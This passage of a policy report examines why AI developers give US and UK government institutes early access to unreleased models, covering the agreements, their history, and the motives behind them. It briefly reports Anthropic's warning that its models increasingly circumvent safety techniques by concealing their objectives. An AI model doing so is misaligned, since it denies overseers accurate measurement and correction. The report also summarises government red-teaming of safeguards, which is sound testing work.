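# Why AI Developers Give Some Governments Early Access to Unreleased Models

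## What governments receive, and how the arrangements began

Early access means that a government can test an AI model before its developer releases it to the public or to other partners. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) have given early access to a few governments, mainly those of the United States and the United Kingdom. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The developers with agreements include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Microsoft; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded.

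Neither American federal law nor British law requires a developer to submit a model for testing before release. A company that agrees to testing has to show an unfinished product to outsiders, spend its engineers' time on them, and teach officials things they could later use to regulate it. Companies say they agree because government testers help make models safer. A more suspicious reading is that they want regulatory goodwill (officials' readiness to trust a company and treat it leniently because of how it has behaved), influence over legislation, or government contracts and official favour. Motives may differ between companies, and much depends on what they and governments actually exchange.

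### What a developer hands over

The simplest form of access is an interface that lets evaluators send the model questions or tasks and receive its answers while it runs on the company's own computers. Paying customers get much the same access after release. An interface does not give evaluators the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let anyone with enough computing power run it without the company. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, has announced two rounds of agreements with developers, and neither announcement mentions weights.

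An ordinary interface is poorly suited to some tests because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters. If an evaluator asks for help with a nerve agent and is refused, the evaluator learns that the safeguard held against that wording, but not whether the model knows the chemistry. Which version a government receives therefore matters as much as when it receives it. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released in May 2026, NIST disclosed that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but it did not name the developers or the models.

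Evaluators may also receive information about the system around the model. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI said Anthropic and OpenAI had given it in-depth access, including non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. The law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the same work also mentions documentation. A tester who knows how a filter works can target its weak points immediately, as a well-informed attacker would, instead of spending weeks guessing. But the same knowledge is worth stealing, so a developer may have a good security reason for giving one evaluator less access than another. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), which grew out of expert workshops on evaluators' access to closed models, sets out types of access alongside the risks each brings.

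Staff time is the contribution that outsiders see least. Company employees have to set up the system, explain it, and act on what the evaluators find. Much of this work overlaps with joint research. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's contribution to the American and British partnerships as technical expertise and operational experience. The AI Security Institute has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring a model's written reasoning. Two organisations can do all of this without sharing an unreleased model, so a company that announces a "partnership" with a government institute is not necessarily giving it early access.

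### What the government cannot do with it

None of this gives the tester a veto. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". CAISI's founding instructions, discussed below, task it with voluntary agreements and evaluations but give it no licensing power. If a test reveals something alarming, officials can tell the company and warn colleagues elsewhere in government. The company can then fix the problem, delay the launch, or go ahead. Governments have other ways to press a developer, but the testing agreements as announced do not provide them.

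It is less clear whether evaluators may publish what they find, though they sometimes do. In December 2024 the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gave the public an overview, accompanied by a longer technical report. In November 2026 an Associated Press investigation, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the American centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The centre may have stopped because of terms the companies insisted on, a decision by officials, or a shortage of staff, but outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the agreements.

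### From the White House to Bletchley Park

The arrangements began with voluntary commitments that barely mentioned governments as testers. On 21 July 2023 seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, accepted commitments that President Joe Biden's White House had negotiated. The text, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (Digital Watch, 2023), describes them as a first step that the companies would take immediately. One commitment was to carry out internal and external security testing before release. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the White House limited commitments like this one to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, so they did not cover products already on the market.

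The commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted the day they were announced. An external tester could be a university or a hired firm, so a developer could have kept its commitments without showing the government any models.

Governments became involved in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union met ten companies to discuss testing. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom; the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which resulted from the meeting, is a chair's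 statement rather than a signed agreement. Those present "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks, both before and after deployment. No company committed to providing a specific model to a specific government by a set date.

The Bletchley text is better read as a loose commitment, though people have remembered it as a firmer one. The UK government told the press that governments now had a role in seeing that external testing happened, and that companies were no longer solely responsible for judging safety. By the following year, UK AISI was referring to "the testing agreement at Bletchley". A company may still feel bound by a vague promise if it made that promise in front of ten governments.

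From the start, the statement gave a special position to the government of the country where a model was developed and gave other governments a weaker claim to the test results, which matters a good deal for later disputes. Governments accepted a role in ensuring external testing of frontier models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". They planned to share results, where they safely could, with countries where a model would be deployed, and the participants added that none of this reduced those countries' right to protect their own citizens. Taken literally, the statement would have made the United States the natural tester of nearly every leading Western model.

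### The British institute

At the summit, Britain launched the AI Safety Institute, the successor to a government taskforce on frontier AI, and aimed to have evaluations ready for the models due in 2024. Ministers gave the institute the job of testing advanced systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and arranging voluntary information sharing between companies, governments and the public. They argued that companies were doing most evaluations internally, where nobody else could check them.

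The AI Security Institute reported in 2024 that it had already tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies since the Bletchley summit. In a later progress report, it counted several pre-deployment tests. The public record is thin, with no list of models or developers, but it shows that companies gave Britain access to unreleased models within months of the summit, before any of them had a formal agreement with the American institute.

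On 14 February 2025 the institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". Some of its work with companies now falls under broader memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of intent, not contracts. The UK government has signed such memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and each includes a commitment to work with the institute. Microsoft also has an agreement. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute tests leading systems before and after deployment and shares its findings with the developers. But a memorandum with the whole government covers far more than model testing, and a company may value other parts of it more.

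### The American agreements

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, after Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The US and UK institutes soon agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The announcement does not specify whether developers would have to consent each time one institute gave the other access to their models.

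Formal agreements with companies followed in August 2024, first with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under each memorandum, the institute would get access to the company's "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's announcement did not define a "major" new model or specify how long before release the institute would get it, so either a week or two months would satisfy the published wording, though the difference matters greatly to a tester.

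The two companies praised the deal in different terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios for its article *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* that the institute's expertise would help test models rigorously before wide deployment. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, spoke of the institute's role in defining American leadership and of a framework for the rest of the world. Launch-day remarks are weak evidence of motive, but these cited benefits beyond safety.

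The arrangement survived Donald Trump's return to the presidency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he kept voluntary agreements with developers among the institute's duties. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI is therefore expected to defend abroad the same industry it tests, which is unusual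 for an examiner and bears on how far it can serve as a neutral check.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST added that the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports a spokesperson's confirmation that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships continued under updated memoranda. The new announcement contains more about security agencies than the 2024 one. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies. NIST also said the government would better understand "the state of international AI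 competition" as a result. The timing suggests a possible link to White House policy, since the announcement came a day after news reports that the White House was considering closer oversight, including clearance of new models before release.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST gave this total straight after a sentence that covered pre-release tests, post-deployment assessments and other research, so it is not a count of pre-release tests alone. It is not a count of models either, since evaluators can examine one model several times. The total does show that the work had become routine, which an agreement alone would not.

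The body doing that work receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted only days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that three of the testing agency's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to its science adviser and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office, known as ONCD, has led American contacts with developers on model testing since mid-2026.

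By October 2026 the centre also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although the agreements all predate the change. The duties listed on NIST's CAISSI page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Agreement, law and purchase

Governments can get access to a company's model in several ways, which press coverage often conflates. All the access described so far is by agreement. The developer consents, and if it later withdraws its consent, it faces official displeasure but no known penalty under the agreement itself.

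Access required by law is different because a developer that refuses commits an offence or faces a fine. The European Union can demand access to some models under its AI Act. Britain has no equivalent, though its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to rule one out in August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The nearest American precedent was Biden's 2023 order, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives presidents wide powers over industry, to make developers report the results of their own safety tests. Developers still chose and ran those tests, whereas granting access lets somebody else do both. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) recorded the start of the reporting duty, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

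Governments also buy AI, but a ministry with a licence may use a model every day without any right to probe it for weaknesses, and it usually gets the model when other customers do. The trade publication MeriTalk also mentioned recent Pentagon deals with technology companies in its account of the May 2026 agreements, and the companies are often the same. The institutions overlap as well. NIST lists a memorandum under which CAISI supports evaluations for the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, when the government is choosing AI products. A developer that cooperates with CAISI may be thinking of safety, sales, or both.

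Governments can test some models without the developer's permission. The American and British institutes examined Kimi K3, a frontier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only after its release on 16 July 2026, as described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This evaluation did not involve early access, so it is not evidence about why developers grant it.

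### What makes access selective

Access is selective when a developer gives a model to some governments and not others, or gives it to them at different times, in different versions or on different terms. Early access can therefore differ greatly between governments. One might test a model the day before launch, with every safeguard in place and no right to describe the results, while another has had a version without safeguards for six weeks.

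A dispute in 2026 concerned only the timing of access. The Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with UK AISI before release. It reversed that decision in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request did not require the companies to end their partnerships with Britain, but it would have delayed Britain's access until after release. Because the pressure came from Washington, the episode also shows that unequal access between governments does not always reflect a developer's own preference.

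Outsiders can usually find out which governments have an agreement with a company, and sometimes when a test took place. It is much harder to find out which version of a model was tested, or on what terms. NIST has announced the 2024 memoranda, their renegotiated successors and the May 2026 agreements, but has not published the text of any of them. The British government has published its broad memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, but not the working terms on which UK AISI receives a particular model. Even the White House's general framework for voluntary testing, which officials finished in August 2026, was still unpublished the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

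## Safety testing and government expertise as reasons for access

Outsiders have to infer a company's reasons for giving a government early access from what its people wrote and said, and from what the company did. People write more candidly in some documents than in others, mainly because false statements in those documents have worse consequences.

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, and investors can sue over material misstatements or omissions in it. Its lawyers therefore have reason to admit things that its press office would leave out, and to list everything that could go wrong. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A filing is thus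 good evidence that a danger is real, but it shows little about how much the danger worries the executives.

Internal memos rank next. Their writers aren't trying to impress an outside audience, but memos mostly become public through leaks and lawsuits, so outsiders see only a few, chosen by someone else. In policy submissions, companies tell officials what they want and sometimes what they would offer in return, though they write these papers to persuade. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House, for example, paired voluntary testing with relief from state laws. Press statements come last because companies risk almost nothing by making them, and some companies have not kept their public pledges about testing.

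What a company does is better evidence of its motives than any of these, especially when it is expensive, but one act can have several motives. The same month of testing can expose a flaw, please a minister and help a sales team. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, points out that giving the US government early access can bring a company an advantage in procurement. That advantage would not make the testing less useful. A better question is whether the company would still grant access if one of the benefits vanished. The table shows what to expect if one motive dominated.

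| Main motive | Which governments get access | When | To what | If the reward disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better safety testing | Those with the most capable testers | Early enough to fix what they find | Versions without safeguards, technical details, staff time | Access continues while testers keep finding flaws |
| Regulatory goodwill | Those whose officials can investigate or restrict the company | Before launches likely to alarm officials | Enough to show cooperation | Access shrinks if officials turn hostile anyway |
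| Influence over legislation | Those with a law in prospect | While politicians are deciding | Whatever shows that voluntary testing works | Access lapses once the law passes or the threat fades |
| Contracts and official favour | Large buyers, and governments that control exports | Ahead of rivals and of purchasing decisions | Versions that suit official users | Access shrinks once the business is lost for good |

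Every proposed motive could apply to the United States. It has the specialists and the power to restrict exports, its politicians are arguing over AI laws, and its agencies buy AI. American access alone therefore does little to show which motives matter, and how developers treat other governments is better evidence. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to open their models to the European Union's AI Office because it is a regulator. This suggests that they care about more than finding flaws, since a regulator can fine a company for flaws it finds. A company can still sincerely want better testing while preferring a tester that cannot punish it.

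### What a government can add

Developers mostly cite government expertise as the reason for early access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits government teams with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system, and how).

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because much of the knowledge needed to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help a bomb-maker is secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the American nuclear arsenal. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year probing its Claude models in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy,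 medicine or policy. The agency had prepared the list at a level of classification that let Anthropic's staff read it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically.

In a preliminary test on hundreds of invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. A perfect score on a small number of harmless prompts is therefore weak evidence about false alarms in daily use. When Anthropic ran the classifier on live conversations, it flagged some harmless ones about news from the Middle East. A further step, reviewing flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

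Anthropic could hardly have built this safeguard alone, but the project is weaker evidence for early access. A list of warning signs works just as well on a model the public already uses, and Anthropic did not say that the NNSA needed to see unreleased versions. The argument for early access is that a new model may be able to do dangerous things its predecessor could not, and the safeguard should be ready on launch day. This argument is much stronger for a large jump in capability than for a routine update.

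Governments have less of a monopoly on expertise in cybersecurity. Private firms employ excellent hackers, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws. Intelligence agencies add knowledge of which groups are attacking whom, and with what tools. That could be valuable to a developer, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's 2025 account gives an example of classified intelligence changing a safeguard.

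OpenAI has also argued that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems, because no American state can fully replicate the expertise, resources and access that testing requires. This is probably true of nuclear and intelligence matters. The argument also serves OpenAI's interests, since the company would rather deal with the federal government than with fifty states.

Governments can also offer independence. Their testers do not rely on the developer for their income, and UK AISI has published results that no company would have chosen to advertise. But governments have their own interests, and CAISI is not neutral about the industry because it has a duty to defend American developers abroad.

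### The joint tests of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. These accounts are the most detailed public evidence that government testing improves safety.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's July 2025 examination of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. CAISI's specialists found two previously unknown weaknesses. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to pose as the user on other websites. The specialists at first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the weaknesses useless to an attacker, but after further work they demonstrated an attack that succeeded about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and its engineers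 fixed the problem within one business day.

That is a good result, but CAISI found the weaknesses when people were already using ChatGPT Agent. It had used its early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product. Early access probably made the search quicker, but it did not prevent the product from launching with those weaknesses.

In May 2025, UK AISI started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those intended for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI's testers would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by better enforcing its usage rules, and to others by retraining the programs that screen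 conversations. It did not say how long these fixes took.

By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Defeating the whole system now took sophisticated methods, and developing an attack triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. The testers also had advantages that no criminal would have, because OpenAI had turned off account bans for them and let them read its internal monitoring models' reasoning. An outsider therefore might not have found everything in the testers' more than a dozen reports.

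Anthropic gave both institutes successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to stop people tricking a model into giving prohibited help. The institutes tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before and after release, and found weaknesses at both stages. Anthropic's engineers patched some, but restructured the safeguard after one discovery because a patch would have left related weaknesses open. Anthropic did not publish how many weaknesses the institutes found or how long the repairs took.

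NIST followed with CAISI's own account, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), on 25 September. It is a few paragraphs long, contains no figures and refers readers to the companies' posts, as the AI Security Institute had done on the day the posts appeared. Every number in the public record of these tests therefore comes from the companies whose products were tested. The findings are probably sound, because the institutes are unlikely to have recommended posts they knew to be false. But the companies may have been selective about which findings they published. Neither mentioned a finding that delayed a launch, or one that it had decided not to fix.

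Even so, the companies seem to have wanted more than to be seen cooperating, which would have taken far less effort. Anthropic kept in daily contact with the testers during critical phases, gave them the design of its safeguards and a record of known weaknesses, and let them see in real time how its filters scored each attempt. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI. OpenAI also expected other benefits, listing trust, wider adoption of AI and better-informed governments among the reasons the work mattered. It has since cited the same tests in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* to support its case for common industry practices.

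### Private evaluators with deeper access

Developers have also used outside testers other than governments. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns separate from the government testing. Anthropic's summary of its voluntary commitments lists METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as an external evaluator alongside the two government institutes.

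In autumn 2026, private evaluators received more extensive access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NIST described nothing comparable when it announced CAISI's agreements in May 2026.

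If private evaluators can work inside the company, a developer needs governments for less, but it still needs them for classified knowledge. METR could hire a former weapons scientist, but that person could not use classified information on Anthropic's computers, whereas CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments.

Governments also need to prepare for new models. UK AISI says its work with developers is meant both to improve the developers' security and to help governments understand the risks. If a new model can break into the kind of software that hospitals use, a government that learns this a month before release can warn the hospitals. A private evaluator's report to the developer would not warn them. This is the best safety argument for access before release in particular, because the warning loses most of its value once attackers have the model too. It benefits the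 public more than the developer's product, which may be why companies talk about it less than about the flaws they have fixed.

Governments could also, in principle, have the power to block risky models, which no private evaluator could hold. Anthropic proposed giving governments this power in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*), but CAISI and UK AISI do not have it.

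Investigating some of the most serious safety problems requires no state secrets. Anthropic has warned investors that its models are getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned with its intentions "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investigating this problem takes long, close access to the models and the people who train them. Embedded researchers are probably better placed to do it than a small government office that gets a new model some weeks before launch. Safety testing is therefore a convincing reason to show governments what a model can do with weapons or computer networks, but a less convincing reason to give them priority over private evaluators on everything else.

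Anthropic also gives access to METR, a private organization that cannot award contracts or pass laws, which suggests that the company wants outside scrutiny even when it brings no official reward. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that embedding evaluators is the only part of Anthropic's plan for pacing AI development that the company will carry out on its own. It wants the rest to apply across the industry.

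Even when it is sincere, inviting in a private evaluator can also have political benefits for a company, such as helping it argue for the laws it prefers. Anthropic announced the METR arrangement eleven days before its S-1 became public. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), sets out principles for AI legislation and presents the company's voluntary actions as steps towards them.

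### Whether the testers had enough time

The testers in the 2025 projects had deep access, but it is less clear whether they had enough time, because neither company disclosed how many days the institutes spent with a near-final version before launch. UK AISI had about two months before ChatGPT Agent came out and three before GPT-5, which allowed several rounds of attacks and fixes. OpenAI did not say how early CAISI got ChatGPT Agent.

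Both companies concluded that a continuing relationship finds more problems than a single test before launch. RUSI is also sceptical of pre-release results on their own. It notes that developers concede that many of their evaluations use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks and that scores depend on the tools used with the model. If that is right, a fixed period of early access matters less to a product's security than testing that starts during development and continues after release. A short preview could still be enough for officials who mainly want to know what is coming.

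Delaying a release also costs money. According to Anthropic's S-1, the company's Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for capabilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company may delay, restrict or withhold the model because of the results. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, doubts whether such safeguards would survive a missed revenue target, and suggests that boards calculate what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. Under the company's separate safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final judgement on whether its risk assessments and release plans are adequate. The same two officers would receive any worrying result from a government laboratory as advice, when delay is most expensive.

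Developers can choose to make more time for testing. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The decision suggests he thought the usual pace of releases left too little time for that work, whoever did the testing.

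### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, shows that the safety motive has some legal basis. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Nolan reported that the company also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover. That risk gives Anthropic a self-interested reason to let competent outsiders look for what could cause such an incident.

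*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of export controls, and the White House's framework for testing models before release among its difficulties with Washington. This indicates that its lawyers think government testing could hurt the business, a risk that the company's posts about partnership with the institutes don't mention. It doesn't prove that Anthropic regrets being tested, because the risk factors in a filing aren't meant to cover benefits.

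Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) draws on the company's prospectus to describe two episodes of government action affecting Anthropic. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic warned that something similar could happen again. According to RUSI, the June order came three days after Fable 5's launch and arose partly from a disagreement over a suspected security flaw. After that, a developer would prefer to have such a disagreement before launch, when losing would mean a delay rather than a shutdown.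 Early access would then serve both safety and the developer's standing with officials, and documents are unlikely to show how much each motive mattered.

The February order comes closer to the test in the table's last column because it took away a reward. Anthropic lost federal business, yet its testing partnership with CAISI was still running in May under renegotiated terms. This counts against the idea that it cooperated only to win contracts. RUSI's alternative explanation is that a company with a supply-chain label has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access. Anthropic may also have hoped to win the business back. A district court largely sided with the company in August, an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. While that request is pending, Anthropic could still recover the contracts, and a company hoping to do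 so would cooperate much as one that cared only about safety would.

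## Goodwill with regulators

An official who trusts a developer because of its past behavior might call before opening an investigation, accept the company's account of an accident, or give it a month to fix a flaw that would get a rival fined. Officials rarely record doing this, so regulatory goodwill is hard to document.

Goodwill with regulators differs from public reputation, which is what customers, job applicants and voters think of a company. A company builds its public reputation through things these people can see, such as safety reports, but it can impress officials entirely in private. Goodwill also differs from an explicit bargain, in which each side states what it wants in return, as OpenAI did when it asked for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary testing. A company seeking goodwill gives something first and relies on officials to remember it.

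### Why access might impress an official

Officials cannot see how careful a developer is, and a company's claim to take safety seriously doesn't help them because every company makes it. They can look instead for an act that a careless company would find too burdensome to copy. The economist Michael Spence worked out this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which is about employers who cannot tell which applicants are able. He showed that if studying takes able people less effort, a degree can reveal ability even when the course teaches nothing useful.

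Suppose that signing an access agreement brings any developer goodwill worth B. Signing costs a careful developer c, mostly in engineers' time. A careless developer spends that time too, but testers are also more likely to find something in its model that delays the launch or embarrasses the company, so its cost, C, is higher. Each signs if the benefit exceeds the cost. Signing therefore separates careful developers from careless ones only when

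c < B < C.

Suppose, for example, that signing brings a benefit of B = 10 and imposes a burden of c = 4 on a careful developer and C = 15 on a careless one. The careful developer gains 6 by signing. The careless one would lose 5, so it doesn't sign, and officials can infer that any developer that signs is careful. Now suppose the testers lose the power to delay a launch or publish what they find. The careless developer still has to host them and may face an awkward meeting, but its burden falls to 6. It now gains 4 by signing, so both developers sign and officials can't use a signature to tell them apart.

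The example keeps the reward, B, at 10 even after signatures stop distinguishing careful developers from careless ones. Officials who noticed this would reward signing less, and if B fell below 6, careless developers would no longer sign. Such a signature therefore brings the full reward only while officials are slow to notice or have their own reasons to give it, such as a prime minister's wish for an agreement to announce.

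The real agreements look more like the second case. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can delay a launch, and developers have considerable control over what outside testers publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, that results from before a model's release are confidential unless OpenAI approves their publication, and that some government findings stay internal because the testers prefer it (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). Anthropic lets evaluators publish, but reviews their text first and may redact it. Google publishes its own summary of what testers found and decides the final content.

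A careless developer still runs some risk by giving testers access. The Commerce Department's export restrictions of June 2026 took two Anthropic models off the market without relying on a veto in a testing agreement, and a company with something to hide might not want to help officials look for it. But that risk arises only when a tester gets the model. Careful and careless developers alike give up almost nothing by promising access, so officials will probably learn little from a promise until the company delivers.

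### The promises to Britain

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic visited the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak got each of them to agree to let a new government taskforce test their latest models before release. In June, a month before the White House commitments, Sunak told a technology conference that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access".

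His officials had negotiated that wording but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still working out what it meant. The government asked for the models' weights. The companies considered this unacceptable, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. Officials dropped the request once they realized that a chat interface was enough for the tests they wanted to run, and they privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

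Officials also worried that company staff would watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. Testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that can plan advanced experiments on one can do so on the other. TIME reported that officials concluded it was far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them, because the institute could not do its job without access.

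At Bletchley in November 2023, Sunak announced that governments and companies would test new models together before release, although the written statement was looser. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Security Institute a model before its release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. In its newsletter summary of the story, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, pointed out that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without giving the institute any time to test it. The next month the institute published *Our fourth progress report*, whose headline results came from models that were already public.

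Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained about companies having to satisfy many jurisdictions, and Meta argued that as an American company it should have to follow only American rules. Others at the companies mentioned the risks of leaking trade secrets and slowing down releases.

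Commenters on the newsletter disagreed about whether the companies had broken a promise. One suspected that there was nothing beyond the vague Bletchley statement. Another thought the companies had probably made some kind of verbal agreement and violated its spirit, but that nobody could point to a written commitment they had broken. The second view seems fairer, since no company denied having made a promise in the replies the newsletter quoted.

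The companies' objections also complicate the idea that giving early access signals carefulness. Delay, leaks and duplicated work are drawbacks for careful developers as much as for careless ones. In Britain, they seem to have outweighed any goodwill Meta could have gained. Anthropic, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers have since ranked first for safety, was also among the companies that had not provided a model by April 2024. An official at the time could not have taken a missing model as good evidence of carelessness.

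Access soon improved. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among these, and people with knowledge of the work told TIME that Google's Gemini Ultra was another. Two of them said its test had found no significant new risks. Politico's story may have shamed OpenAI and Anthropic into cooperating, but both had also signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. The two institutes were testing models together, so giving Britain access too probably required little more of the companies.

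### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

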